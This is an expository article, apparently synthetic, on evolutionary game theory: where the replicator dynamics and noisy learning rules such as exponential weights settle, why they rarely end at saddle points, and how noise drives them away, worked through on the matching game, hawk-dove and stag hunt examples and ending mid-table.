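# Saddle points, noise and mixed equilibria: where the replicator dynamics and noisy learning rules settle

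## What are the replicator dynamics, and what makes a resting point stable or unstable?

The replicator dynamics are a differential equation from game theory that describes how the shares of competing strategies change over time. A strategy that earns more than the average gains share and one that earns less loses it, at a speed that depends on the size of the gap. The equation comes from biology, where *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) used it to model conflicts between animals whose offspring inherit their parents' behaviour. Economists and computer scientists later adopted it as a model of learning, replacing the population shares with one player's probabilities of choosing each option.

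From any given start, the equation produces a single path, with no randomness. Many of these paths settle at a resting point. Near some resting points a small disturbance dies away, and near others it grows. This difference hardly matters for an undisturbed path, but it matters a great deal for learning rules with random payoffs or choices, because those rules follow the replicator dynamics only on average and chance constantly disturbs them.

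### Games and equilibria

A finite game consists of some players, a finite list of options for each player, called pure strategies, and a payoff to every player for every combination of pure strategies. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, one for each pure strategy, that add up to 1. A player's mixed strategies form a simplex, which is a line segment for two pure strategies and a triangle for three. Its corners are the pure strategies.

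In a matching game, two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Player 1 chooses A with probability x, and player 2 chooses A with probability y. Each pair of mixed strategies is then a point (x, y) in the unit square, which is the game's strategy space. A face of a strategy space is the part in which the players use only a given subset of their strategies. The square's nine faces are its four corners, its four sides and the square itself. The square's interior is the set of points where each player chooses both A and B with positive probability.

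A best reply is a strategy that earns the most against what the other players are doing, and in a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. In the matching game, A earns player 1 an average of y, and B earns 1 − y. So player 1's only best reply is A when y is above 1/2 and B when y is below 1/2. The same holds for player 2 with x in place of y. The game therefore has three Nash equilibria: (1, 1), where both always choose A; (0, 0), where both always choose B; and (1/2, 1/2), where each chooses A or B with equal probability. At (1/2, 1/2), neither player can do better by switching, because every strategy earns 1/2.

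The equilibria (1, 1) and (0, 0) are strict, meaning that each player's strategy is the only best reply, so a player who deviates earns less. A player who deviates from (1/2, 1/2) earns the same. Strict equilibria are always pure. A mixture can be a best reply only if each of its pure strategies does equally well alone, so it is never the only best reply. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability Under Regularized Learning in Games*, add that only strict equilibria stay in the same place when the payoffs change slightly. If player 1 earned 1.2 instead of 1 for a match on A, the two corners would remain equilibria, but the mixed equilibrium would shift to y = 1/2.2, or about 0.45.

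### The replicator equation

Suppose that n individuals in a population of N use a certain strategy, that their number grows at rate r, and that the whole population grows at the average rate R. The strategy's share, n/N, then grows at rate r − R. Taylor and Jonker let the payoff play the part of the growth rate, and the replicator equation follows:

change in a strategy's share = share × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff).

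In the one-population version, everybody meets opponents from the same pool. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) write it as xᵢ' = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax) in their survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, xᵢ' is its rate of change, A is the table of payoffs, (Ax)ᵢ is strategy i's average payoff against the current population, and x·Ax is the population's average payoff.

When the players have different roles, such as buyer and seller, each role has its own population and its own equation. The payoff of a strategy then depends on what the other players are doing and not at all on how common the strategy is among users in its own role. The same equations describe a fixed group of learners, each of whom adjusts a private list of probabilities. If a player has only two strategies, the gap between the payoff of A and the average payoff is (1 − x) times the gap between A and B.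 For the matching game this gives

x' = x(1 − x)(2y − 1),
y' = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Because the share multiplies everything else in the equation, a strategy with share zero stays at zero, however high its payoff would be. A path that starts on a face therefore never leaves it, and one that starts in the interior may approach the boundary but never reaches it in finite time.

### Exponential weights in small steps

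The equation also arises from a learning rule that involves no populations. Under exponential weights, also known as Hedge, a player keeps a score for each pure strategy, adds to it the payoff that the strategy earned or would have earned in each round, and plays each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012), in *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, give the derivation for two strategies. Let U be the score of A minus the score of B, and let h be the length of a step. The rule is

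U(t + h) = U(t) + h × (payoff of A − payoff of B), with x = exp(U)/(1 + exp(U)).

As h shrinks to zero, U changes at a rate equal to the payoff gap. The slope of x as a function of U is x(1 − x). Multiplying the two gives x' = x(1 − x) × (payoff gap), which is the replicator equation.

Exponential weights closely matches the replicator equation even at modest step sizes. In the matching game at x = y = 0.6, the payoff gap is 0.2, and one step of exponential weights with h = 0.1 moves x from 0.6 to 0.60479. The replicator equation gives a speed of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, so x moves by about 0.0048 over the same interval.

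In the noisy form of the rule that Boone and Mertikopoulos describe, each player draws one pure strategy from the current probabilities, and the scores change by a step size times the payoffs against the opponents' draws. Averaged over the draws, the scores still move as before, so the replicator dynamics are the rule's mean dynamic, the differential equation that its average motion follows.

The mean dynamic is a weaker guide to the long run than its derivation suggests. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, restates a theorem that Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 about another rule, cross-learning, in which a player shifts probability towards the strategy just played in proportion to its payoff. As the step size goes to zero, the random process converges to the replicator dynamics over any fixed finite stretch of time. The theorem does not establish where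 the process ends up if it runs forever with a fixed step size.

### Resting points, eigenvalues and the saddle

At a resting point all the rates of change are zero. The matching game has five resting points, at the four corners of the square and at its centre. Two of the corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are not Nash equilibria, because the players always mismatch there and earn nothing, so either player would gain by switching. They are still resting points because the missing strategy has share zero and cannot grow. Laraki and Mertikopoulos describe resting points as restricted equilibria, meaning equilibria of the smaller game in which only the strategies already in use are available.

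A resting point is stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays as close as one likes. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all paths from nearby converge to it. The usual way to find out is linearisation, which replaces the equation near the resting point by the linear equation that approximates it best. At the centre of the matching game, write a = x − 1/2 and b = y − 1/2 for the two displacements. Substituting gives x' = b/2 − 2a²b exactly. Very near the centre the second term is negligible, and likewise for y, which leaves

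a' = b/2 and b' = a/2.

Adding the two equations shows that the sum a + b grows at rate 1/2, and subtracting them shows that the difference a − b shrinks at rate 1/2. These rates, +1/2 and −1/2, are the eigenvalues of the linearisation. Each has a corresponding direction, along which a displacement grows or shrinks without changing direction. The eigenvalue +1/2 corresponds to (1, 1), in which both players become more inclined to A, and −1/2 corresponds to (1, −1), in which one player leans towards A and the other towards B.

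A resting point like this one, which attracts along some directions and repels along others, is a saddle point. A path that starts at a = 0.011 and b = −0.009 first moves closer to the centre, because the shrinking difference between a and b, 0.02, is larger than their growing sum, 0.002. The two are equal after about 2.3 units of time. From then on the sum is larger, and the state leaves towards (1, 1). The state keeps approaching the centre only if the sum is exactly zero. The stable manifold of a saddle point is the set of starting points from which paths converge to it. Here it is the diagonal x + y = 1 without its two end corners.

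The same calculation at the corners completes the picture:

| Resting point | Nash equilibrium? | Eigenvalues | Nearby paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | yes, strict | −1, −1 | converge to it |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | no | +1, +1 | move away |
| (1/2, 1/2) | yes, not strict | +1/2, −1/2 | almost all move away in the end |

Each eigenvalue at a corner equals the gain a player would make by switching to the strategy not in use there, which is 1 at a mismatch and −1 at a match. Hofbauer and Sigmund state more generally that, for one population, a resting point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when none of the eigenvalues that belong to unused strategies is positive.

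Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case displacements rotate and the real part gives their rate of growth. If all real parts are negative, the resting point is asymptotically stable. If any real part is positive, the point is unstable, and it is called linearly unstable. If the largest real part is zero, the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether the point is stable. For example, if player 2 in the matching game instead earns 1 for a mismatch, the eigenvalues at the centre become +i/2 and −i/2. The paths are then closed loops along which x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is constant. Paths that start near the centre stay near it without converging to it, so the centre is stable but not asymptotically stable.

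### The folk theorem

The link between equilibrium and stability in the table is no accident of the matching game. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. For the replicator dynamics with one equation per player, Laraki and Mertikopoulos summarise it in four statements:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a resting point.
- If a path that starts in the interior converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.
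- Every stable point is a Nash equilibrium.
- A point is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict equilibrium.

The middle two follow from a short argument. If a resting point is not a Nash equilibrium, some unused strategy earns more there than the player's average, and by continuity it also does so nearby. Along an interior path that stayed nearby, this strategy's growth rate would stay above some positive constant, so its share would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. As Laraki and Mertikopoulos observe, the proof needs only one interior path that stays close. A saddle point can meet this condition without being stable, as the centre of the matching game does.

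Strict equilibria are asymptotically stable because every other strategy earns strictly less near them, so its share decays exponentially. No other state is asymptotically stable, and the matching game shows why for interior states. Dividing both of its equations by x(1 − x)y(1 − y) changes the speed of travel along each path but not the path itself. The new rate for x depends only on y and the new rate for y only on x, so the flow preserves area. It can stretch a small patch in one direction and squeeze it in another, but it cannot shrink the patch to a point, as an attracting interior state would have to do. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the argument works for all two-player games and extends to more players. Applied inside a face, it also excludes mixed equilibria that use only some strategies. Pure equilibria that are not strict fail because some player has an equally good alternative.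 Nothing moves along the edge of the strategy space that leads to this alternative, so a state displaced along the edge does not come back. Ritzberger and Weibull (1993) report in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games* that virtually only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable in a wider class of selection dynamics as well.

With a single population, strict equilibria are still asymptotically stable, but mixed equilibria can be too. In Garrido-Merchán's example, animals contest a resource either as hawks, who fight, or as doves, who yield. A hawk earns −1 against a hawk and 2 against a dove, while a dove earns 0 against a hawk and 1 against a dove. If p is the share of hawks, the replicator equation is p' = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Its eigenvalue at p = 1/2 is −1/2, so the even mixture is asymptotically stable. This happens because more hawks mean more fights between hawks, which lowers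 their payoffs.

This correction disappears when two separate populations play the same game against each other, because hawks in the same population never meet. The equations become x' = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and y' = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x). These are the equations of the matching game with the second player's labels swapped, and the even mixture is now a saddle point.

### Two meanings of "stochastic stability"

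When learning is random, "stable" has two senses that are easy to confuse. One is stochastic asymptotic stability, which Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) study in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, using a model of learning with random shocks to payoffs. A state has this property if, for any probability below 1, the process stays near the state and converges to it with at least that probability whenever it starts close enough. This property is local, and several states of one game can have it. In the paper's model, the states that have it are exactly the strict equilibria.

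In the other sense, a combination of strategies is stochastically stable if the long-run fraction of time the process spends there stays positive as the rate of mistakes goes to zero. Players occasionally choose badly, so the process keeps returning to every combination. Garrido-Merchán computes an example with two hunters. Each gets a payoff of 4 if they hunt a stag together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 1 for hunting the stag alone. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both strict equilibria, so both are stochastically asymptotically stable in the model of Cauvin and colleagues. But when one hunter at a time revises, choosing the better option with a probability that rises towards 1 as the noise falls, the share of time at the hare equilibrium grows from 0.427 with much noise to 0.99995 with very little. Only the hare equilibrium, which has the lower payoff,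 is stochastically stable in the long-run sense.

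## How can the replicator dynamics come to rest at a saddle point?

The replicator dynamics reach a saddle point only if they start on its stable manifold. The starting point can lie there by coincidence, because identical players start with the same strategy shares, or because some strategy has a share of zero from the outset. The matching game can be solved exactly, so we can use it to see how precise the coincidence has to be.

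### The paths into the centre of the matching game

In the matching game, the two players' probabilities of choosing A, x and y, follow x' = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and y' = y(1 − y)(2x − 1). The logarithm of x(1 − x) therefore changes at rate (1 − 2x)(2y − 1), and the logarithm of y(1 − y) changes at the equal rate (1 − 2y)(2x − 1). So the ratio x(1 − x)/(y(1 − y)) stays constant along every path.

*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) uses a general form of this law for coordination games, in which both players always receive the same payoff. If such a game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, we can sum the logarithms of each player's current probabilities, weighting each by the equilibrium probability of that strategy. The difference between the two players' sums never changes. In the matching game, all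 the equilibrium probabilities are 1/2, and the difference is half the logarithm of the ratio above.

At the centre the ratio equals 1, so a path that converges to the centre must have ratio 1 all the way. The condition x(1 − x) = y(1 − y) factorises into (x − y)(1 − x − y) = 0, which leaves two lines. On the line x = y, the equation becomes x' = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), and x moves away from 1/2. On the line x + y = 1, it becomes

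x' = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

and x moves towards 1/2 from either side. This proves that the stable manifold is the whole diagonal, whereas linearisation describes paths only near the centre.

To find out how fast the state moves along the line, let z = ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds that player 1 chooses A. Then z' = 1 − 2x = −tanh(z/2), and it follows that sinh(z/2) changes at rate −sinh(z/2)/2, where sinh(u) stands for (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/2. So sinh(z/2) decays as exp(−t/2). If the players start at x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 and sinh(z/2) starts at 4/3. With s = (4/3)exp(−t/2), the solution is

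x = 1/2 + s/(2√(1 + s²)), y = 1 − x.

The players' average payoff keeps rising, from 0.18 at the start towards 1/2, although it would be 1 at either corner where they match.

Now let player 2 start a millionth higher, at y = 0.100001. Write w for the log-odds of player 2. Because the ratio is constant, sinh(z/2) and sinh(w/2) obey a pair of linear equations, and to within a few parts in a million the solution is

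sinh(z/2) = (4/3)exp(−t/2) + exp(t/2)/600,000,
sinh(w/2) = −(4/3)exp(−t/2) + exp(t/2)/600,000.

The second term starts out negligible and grows as fast as the first one shrinks.

| Time | (x, y) from (0.9, 0.1) | (x, y) from (0.9, 0.100001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9000, 0.1000) | (0.9000, 0.1000) |
| 5 | (0.5544, 0.4456) | (0.5544, 0.4456) |
| 10 | (0.5045, 0.4955) | (0.5046, 0.4956) |
| 15 | (0.5004, 0.4996) | (0.5019, 0.5011) |
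| 20 | (0.5000, 0.5000) | (0.5184, 0.5183) |
| 25 | (0.5000, 0.5000) | (0.7041, 0.7041) |
| 30 | (0.5000, 0.5000) | (0.9918, 0.9918) |

The disturbed path comes closest to the centre at about t = 13.6. Both coordinates stay within 0.1 of 1/2 from t = 3.8 until t = 23.4, and the path takes 28 units of time to reach (0.95, 0.95). Exponential weights with step size 0.1 would take 280 rounds, and for most of them the players seem to have settled on the mixed equilibrium. Making the initial error ten times smaller adds only 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.6 units of time. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the size of a rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic, delays arrival at (0.95, 0.95) until about t = 74.

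### Identical players with identical starts

To start on x + y = 1, one player must lean towards A exactly as much as the other leans towards B, which would be an odd coincidence in the matching game. But if the players earn 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, like two drivers who each want the empty one of two roads, the equations are those of the two-population hawk–dove game. The stable manifold of the centre is then the line x = y, which contains every start where the two players have the same probabilities.

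If x and y are equal, their rates of change are too, and they stay equal. On the line x = y, the equation reduces to the one-population version, for which the even mixture is asymptotically stable. Both drivers therefore end up choosing at random and collide half the time, although the game has two strict equilibria in which they never collide. A simulation that tracks only one shared probability would show the saddle point as a stable equilibrium.

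Learning in discrete steps preserves the symmetry too. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, studied two players who choose between two roads, where the cost of a road is half the number of players on it. In the linear version of the learning rule, each player multiplies the probability of each road by 1 − ε × cost, for a constant ε, and rescales. From any start in the interior, this rule converges to a Nash equilibrium if the resting points are isolated, meaning that each has a neighbourhood containing no other. Players who start with the same probabilities continue to match each other, so the only Nash equilibrium they can reach is the mixed one.

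The exponential version, which multiplies by (1 − ε) to the power of the cost, is the exponential weights rule. Palaiopanos and colleagues ran it with an extremely large step, ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰. When both players started with the same strategy, almost every start led to a cycle in which each player picks one road with probability about 0.86, then the other road with that probability in the next round. This step makes the mixed equilibrium unstable even along the line x = y, but it still does not separate the players. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, by Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, studies one-population congestion games with two strategies. The replicator equation always converges in these games, but exponential weights with a large enough step also becomes unstable here and, in all but a special case, chaotic.

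For players with a common payoff, *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) describes when a saddle point is a local maximum among the strategies that all players can share. Suppose a team shares a strategy and no similar shared strategy does better. In a non-degenerate class of games, the team could still improve if its members changed their strategies slightly in different directions, if and only if at least one player is mixing. For example, if the two drivers' probabilities are 1/2 + a and 1/2 + b, their expected payoff is 1/2 − 2ab, which falls if they change their probabilities in the same direction (a = b) and rises if they change them in opposite directions (a = −b).

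### Strategies that start with share zero

The matching game gives an example if we add a third strategy, C, that pays its user 2 whatever the other player does. Matching on A or on B still pays 1, and everything else pays 0. If both players start with probability 0.6 on A, 0.4 on B and zero on C, the path converges to the corner where both always choose A. Without C, this corner is a strict equilibrium. In the full game, either player could gain 1 by switching to C, so the corner has two eigenvalues of +1 and two of −1, which makes it a saddle point. Its stable manifold includes every point from which paths lead to it on the face where neither player uses C.

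This is consistent with the folk theorem, which guarantees that limits are Nash equilibria only for paths that start in the interior. Omitting this condition leads to errors. For example, *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (Bournez and Cohen, 2018) points out that an earlier convergence theorem for a learning rule with this mean dynamic was incorrect, because the process may converge to unstable resting points that are not Nash equilibria.

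Under the replicator equation and both rules of Palaiopanos and colleagues, positive shares stay positive, so a strategy can be absent only if it was absent at the start. Even a tiny initial share changes the outcome. C earns at least 1 more than A, so the ratio of C's share to A's grows at a rate of at least 1. If C starts with a share of one millionth, it overtakes A within ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, units of time.

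### Why the stable manifold has measure zero

Measure generalizes length, area and volume. The line x + y = 1 has length but no area, so its measure in the square is zero. A starting point drawn from any probability density on the square lies on the line with probability zero.

Stable manifolds need not be straight. Panageas and Piliouras worked out the one in a stag hunt where hunting stag together pays 5 each, hunting stag alone pays 0, and hunting hare pays 4 if the other player hunts stag and 2 otherwise. Each player hunts stag with probability 2/3 at the mixed equilibrium. The conserved quantity is the ratio of p²(1 − p) for the two players, where p is the probability of hunting stag, and the stable manifold is the curve

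p₂ = ½(1 − p₁ + √(1 + 2p₁ − 3p₁²)).

The set of starting points that lead to the saddle point has zero area, but it divides the square into two regions. Starting points below it make up 73.64% of the square and lead to both players hunting hare. The remaining 26.36% lead to both hunting stag.

The same holds for any linearly unstable resting point, in any number of dimensions. The proof starts with a local result and then extends it. By the centre-stable manifold theorem, all states whose paths stay forever in a small enough ball around the resting point lie on a smooth surface. At least one direction pushes paths out of the ball, so this surface has at least one dimension less than the strategy space and therefore has measure zero.

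Any path that converges to the resting point, however far away it starts, remains in the ball from some whole number n of time units onwards, so at time n it is on the surface. Its starting point therefore lies in the set we get by running the surface backwards for n units of time. The flow is smooth in both directions, so it can bend and stretch the surface but cannot give it volume. There is one such set for each n, and a countable collection of sets with measure zero has measure zero, so the starting points of all these paths together have measure zero.

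The last step fails if a game has a continuum of unstable resting points, because the union of uncountably many sets of measure zero can have positive measure, as the points of a square do. *Evolutionary Markov Chains, Potential Games and Optimization* (Panageas, 2016) avoids this problem by covering the unstable resting points with countably many balls and applying the theorem in each one.

### Where almost all starts lead

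Almost no starting points lead to unstable resting points, but the other paths need not settle anywhere, since in many games they cycle. The results showing that paths do settle therefore concern games with a potential, a single function that changes in step with the payoff of whichever player switches strategy. One example is congestion games, in which players choose among resources such as roads, and the payoff from each resource depends on how many players use it.

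Panageas and Piliouras prove their result for congestion games in which the cost of each resource is a linear function of the number of users, and for networks in which each player plays a coordination game with every neighbour. In these games, every path of the replicator dynamics converges to a single resting point, and for all starts except a set of measure zero, this point is a weakly stable Nash equilibrium. The result also holds for any other congestion game in which every path converges to a single point.

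Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) introduced weak stability in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, for any two players who randomise, when one sticks to any single strategy in their mix, the other remains indifferent among the strategies in their own mix. The centre of the matching game fails this test, because if player 2 sticks to A, player 1 strictly prefers A.

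A player's own mixture does not affect the payoffs of that player's strategies, so the eigenvalues for the strategies in use add up to zero. These eigenvalues are also real, because the game has a potential. Therefore either at least one is positive, and the equilibrium is linearly unstable, or all are zero. They are all zero only if changing one player's mixture never changes how another player's strategies compare, which is weak stability.

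A weakly stable equilibrium can be mixed. An equilibrium in which only one player randomises is automatically weakly stable, and the payoff ties that let that player randomise can create lines of equilibria that attract many starting points. Ensuring that weakly stable equilibria are pure takes a further assumption about the game. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if the cost of each resource is random and independent of the others, then with probability 1 every weakly stable equilibrium is pure. Their learners, which use multiplicative weights with small enough learning rates, converge to pure equilibria from almost all starting points in almost all congestion games.

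The guarantee is weaker for potential games with one population. According to *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2018), the replicator dynamics in these games converge to local maxima of the potential from an open dense set of starting points. Such a set contains points arbitrarily close to every state, but it can have small measure. The local maxima can also be mixed, as in the hawk–dove game.

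*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Krichene, Drighès and Bayen, 2014) studies congestion games with a continuum of drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic. The conclusion about pure equilibria also does not carry over to these games, because the potential is convex and the Nash equilibria are exactly its minima. A population that splits across several roads can therefore be at a minimum. The only remaining saddle points are states in which some faster road has no drivers.

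### Starts chosen by symmetry or design

Measure-zero theorems show that the replicator dynamics are unlikely to end at a saddle point if the starting point was not chosen with the game's symmetry in mind. For coordination games in which each player has two strategies, Panageas shows that the players reach agreement with probability 1 if their initial probabilities are drawn from any distribution that has a density on the square. Many ordinary ways of setting up learners violate this condition.

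When exponential weights starts with all scores at zero, each player chooses every strategy with equal probability. In the matching game, this is exactly the saddle point, and players who update on expected payoffs stay there forever. In the stag hunt above, the same start doesn't leave them stuck at the saddle point, because (1/2, 1/2) lies well below the stable curve and leads to hunting hare.

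Copying a program can also bring the dynamics to rest at a saddle point. Suppose a designer draws one probability at random and gives it to two copies of the same program. The start then has a density along the line x = y but not on the square. In the game that rewards mismatching, the copies reach the mixed equilibrium with probability 1, even though the line has no area. In the matching game, they reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1, because there x = y is the line along which paths leave the centre. So symmetry is a problem only when the players need to do different things. Drawing a separate start for each copy removes the problem. Making one copy learn twice as fast also removes it, because the stable manifold then curves away from the line x = y. The exception is when both copies start at exactly 1/2.

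The same reasoning applies when a modeller leaves out strategies. Almost all starts in the smaller game may lead to a strict equilibrium of that game. But the smaller game's states form a face that has measure zero in the full strategy space, where the equilibrium may be a saddle point.

Any difference between the copies, such as a rounding error, grows exponentially and eventually carries them away from the saddle point. But learning stops after a finite time, and they may still be close to the saddle point then. In the matching game, if x starts at 0.9 and y starts within about 0.0008 of 0.1, both probabilities are still within 0.1 of the saddle point after 10 units of time. Unlike the stable manifold, the band of such starts has a positive area, which shrinks in proportion to exp(−t/2) as the learning time t increases.

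## Why does noise push a learning rule off a saddle point?

A path of the replicator dynamics that starts on the stable manifold of a saddle point stays on it, but random payoffs or choices keep pushing a learning rule off the manifold. The mean motion then carries the state further away on the same side. However, many learning rules take ever smaller steps, which also shrink the noise, so it is not obvious that the state must escape.

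### Mean motion plus noise

Many learning rules have the form

new state = old state + step size × (mean motion + noise),

where the mean motion depends only on the current state, and the noise averages zero whatever has happened before. Probability theorists call this a stochastic approximation. The name comes from a method for finding the root of an unknown function from noisy measurements.

A step size of 1/n arises naturally when the state is an average of past observations. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives an example with an urn of red and black balls. In each round, somebody draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and then adds one ball of the majority colour. If the share of red balls is x, the new ball is red with probability 3x² − 2x³. Among n balls it changes x by about 1/n, and the mean motion is

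3x² − 2x³ − x = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

This is exactly the replicator equation of the matching game on the line x = y, where 1/2 is unstable.

Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher (2022), in *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games*, put exponential weights into the same form by using the scores as the state. In the matching game, let U be player 1's score for A minus the score for B, and let W be the same difference for player 2. Suppose that both players learn after each round what each of their strategies would have earned. If player 2 chose A, then A would have earned player 1 a payoff of 1 and B nothing, so U rises by one step. If player 2 chose B, U falls by one step. With steps of 1/n,

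U(n+1) = U(n) ± 1/n, with + if player 2 chose A,
W(n+1) = W(n) ± 1/n, with + if player 1 chose A.

The average of the first ±1 is 2y − 1, which is the payoff gap in the replicator equation. The noise is the difference between the actual ±1 and this average. At the centre, where x = y = 1/2, the average is zero, so each score difference moves up or down by the step size with equal probability.

### What the mean dynamic settles

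The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/n add up to roughly ln n. If we measure time by this sum, going from round n to round 2.72n takes one unit of time. Without noise, the path from (0.9, 0.100001) takes 28 units of time to reach (0.95, 0.95), or about e²⁸ (1.4 trillion) rounds.

During one such unit of time, the mean motions add up to an amount that hardly depends on n, while positive and negative noise terms partly cancel. If each noise term has variance at most 1, the variance of the total noise is at most about 1/n² + 1/(n+1)² + …, which is about 1/n. The total noise is therefore typically at most about 1/√n and vanishes as n grows, so over any fixed stretch of time, the process follows the mean dynamic more and more closely. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show this for exponential weights with the feedback described above and steps proportional to 1/nᵃ, for any 0 < a ≤ 1.

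The differential-equation method uses this fact to restrict the limit set, which is the set of states that the process keeps coming arbitrarily close to. The theorem, which Pemantle credits to Michel Benaïm, applies when the noise is bounded and the mean motion does not change too abruptly from one state to the next. With probability 1, the limit set then has three properties:

- It is connected.
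- Paths of the mean dynamic that start in it stay in it, both forwards and backwards in time.
- It contains no smaller attractor, where an attractor is a set that draws in all paths from some neighbourhood.

In the matching game, for example, the limit set cannot consist of the centre, the corner (1, 1) and the path between them, because the corner is a smaller attractor within this set. The game has only five resting points, and the probability of a match rises along every path that is not at rest. When both conditions hold, the theorem implies that the process converges to a single resting point.

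We can rule out the two corners where the players always mismatch. Play can converge to (1, 0) only if U rises to infinity. But near that corner player 2 almost always chooses B, so U falls by about 1/n per round, and these steps add up to minus infinity. The only possible limits left are (1, 1), (0, 0) and the centre.

The theorem does not rule out the centre, because any single resting point is connected, paths that start at it stay there, and it contains no smaller attractor. These properties hold for saddle points as well as strict equilibria.

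An argument based on the mean dynamic alone cannot rule out convergence to the centre, because another rule with the same mean dynamic does converge there. Suppose the players share a random number r, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 in each round. Player 1 chooses A if r is below x, and player 2 chooses A if r is above 1 − y. Player 1 still chooses A with probability x and player 2 with probability y, so the mean motion is unchanged. But on the line x + y = 1, the thresholds x and 1 − y are equal, so the players always mismatch. Every change in U then comes with an opposite change in W, so the state never leaves the line and the mean motion brings it to the centre. The rule is noisy, but its noise never pushes the state across the stable manifold.

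### The escape calculation in one dimension

To see what noise does in an unstable direction, take a state x whose mean motion is λx, so that 0 is the resting point:

x(n+1) = x(n) + (λx(n) + noise)/n.

Without noise, each round multiplies x by 1 + λ/n. Let P(n) be the product of these factors up to round n:

P(n) = (1 + λ)(1 + λ/2)…(1 + λ/(n−1)), with P(1) = 1.

Since the logarithm of 1 + λ/k is about λ/k, P(n) grows like n^λ, up to a constant factor. Dividing the recursion by P(n+1) gives

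x(n+1)/P(n+1) = x(n)/P(n) + noise/(n × P(n+1)).

The first term on the right is the left-hand side one round earlier, so x(n)/P(n) equals the starting value x(1) plus a weighted sum of all the noise so far. The noise from round k has weight 1/(k × P(k+1)), which is roughly 1/k^(1+λ).

If λ is positive, the squares of these weights have a finite sum. The variance of the weighted sum therefore stays bounded, and the sum converges with probability 1. So x(n)/P(n) converges to a random number Z, which depends on the starting value and the noise from every round. If Z is not zero, x(n) is close to Z × P(n) in the long run, and its distance from the resting point grows like n^λ.

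The state can stay near 0 only if Z = 0, which means that the noise exactly cancels the starting value. For coin-flip noise, this has probability zero. Suppose that Z = 0 had a positive probability p. Reversing the flip in round k in every sequence that gives Z = 0 produces a new set of sequences, which also has probability p because the coin is fair. In these new sequences, Z is plus or minus twice the weight of round k. The weights of different rounds are different, so different values of k give disjoint events. There would then be infinitely many disjoint events, each with probability p, which is impossible.

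By the same argument, Z equals any other given value with probability zero. In probability theory, this means that Z has no atoms.

For λ = 1/2, the first five weights are 0.667, 0.267, 0.152, 0.102 and 0.074. If the noise has the same variance in every round, the first round accounts for about 78% of the variance of Z and the first five for about 98%. The direction in which the state leaves therefore depends mostly on the noise in the first few rounds. Later noise still matters, because if the state happens to be exactly at the resting point in round one million, the noise after that round pushes it off.

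If λ is negative, the state converges to 0 in spite of the noise, but the same weights determine how it does so. (The product then has to start late enough that no factor is zero or negative.)

| Value of λ | Long-run behaviour of the state |
|---|---|
| above 0 | moves away like n^λ times a random number |
| between −1/2 and 0 | shrinks like 1/n^\|λ\| times a random number |
| −1/2 | shrinks like √(ln n / n) times a normal random number |
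| below −1/2 | shrinks like 1/√n times a normal random number |

The behavior changes at −1/2 because the squared weights have a finite sum only above that value. Below it, recent noise outweighs the early noise. The paper *Limit theorems for stochastic approximation algorithms* (2011) proves a general version of this result, with a normal limit when the rate of attraction is at least 1/2 and a random limit whose distribution is not identified when the rate is below 1/2.

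An urn from Pemantle's survey shows how slow the attraction can be. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball, returns it, and adds 1,000 balls of its colour and one of the other colour. The share of red balls still converges to 1/2 with probability 1, but λ is only −2/1001, so halving the remaining distance takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws. Even at a stable point, then, early luck can matter for longer than any experiment lasts. At an unstable point, its effect grows over time.

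### A few rounds of the matching game

The line x + y = 1 is the set of states where the sum of the scores, S = U + W, is zero. When both players choose A in round n, S rises by 2/n, and when both choose B, it falls by 2/n. A mismatch leaves S unchanged because the changes in U and W cancel. At the centre, S therefore rises with probability 1/4, falls with probability 1/4 and stays the same with probability 1/2.

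Near the centre, λ is 1/2 for S and −1/2 for U − W, which are also the two eigenvalues of the saddle point. U − W is therefore the borderline case in the table above and shrinks roughly like √(ln n / n).

Suppose that the players are on the line in round 10, with x = 0.6 and y = 0.4. They match with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so S leaves zero in this round with a probability of nearly one half. Here is one possible run, starting from U = 0.405 and W = −0.405:

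| Round | Choices (player 1, player 2) | U | W | S | (x, y) after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, B | 0.305 | −0.305 | 0 | (0.576, 0.424) |
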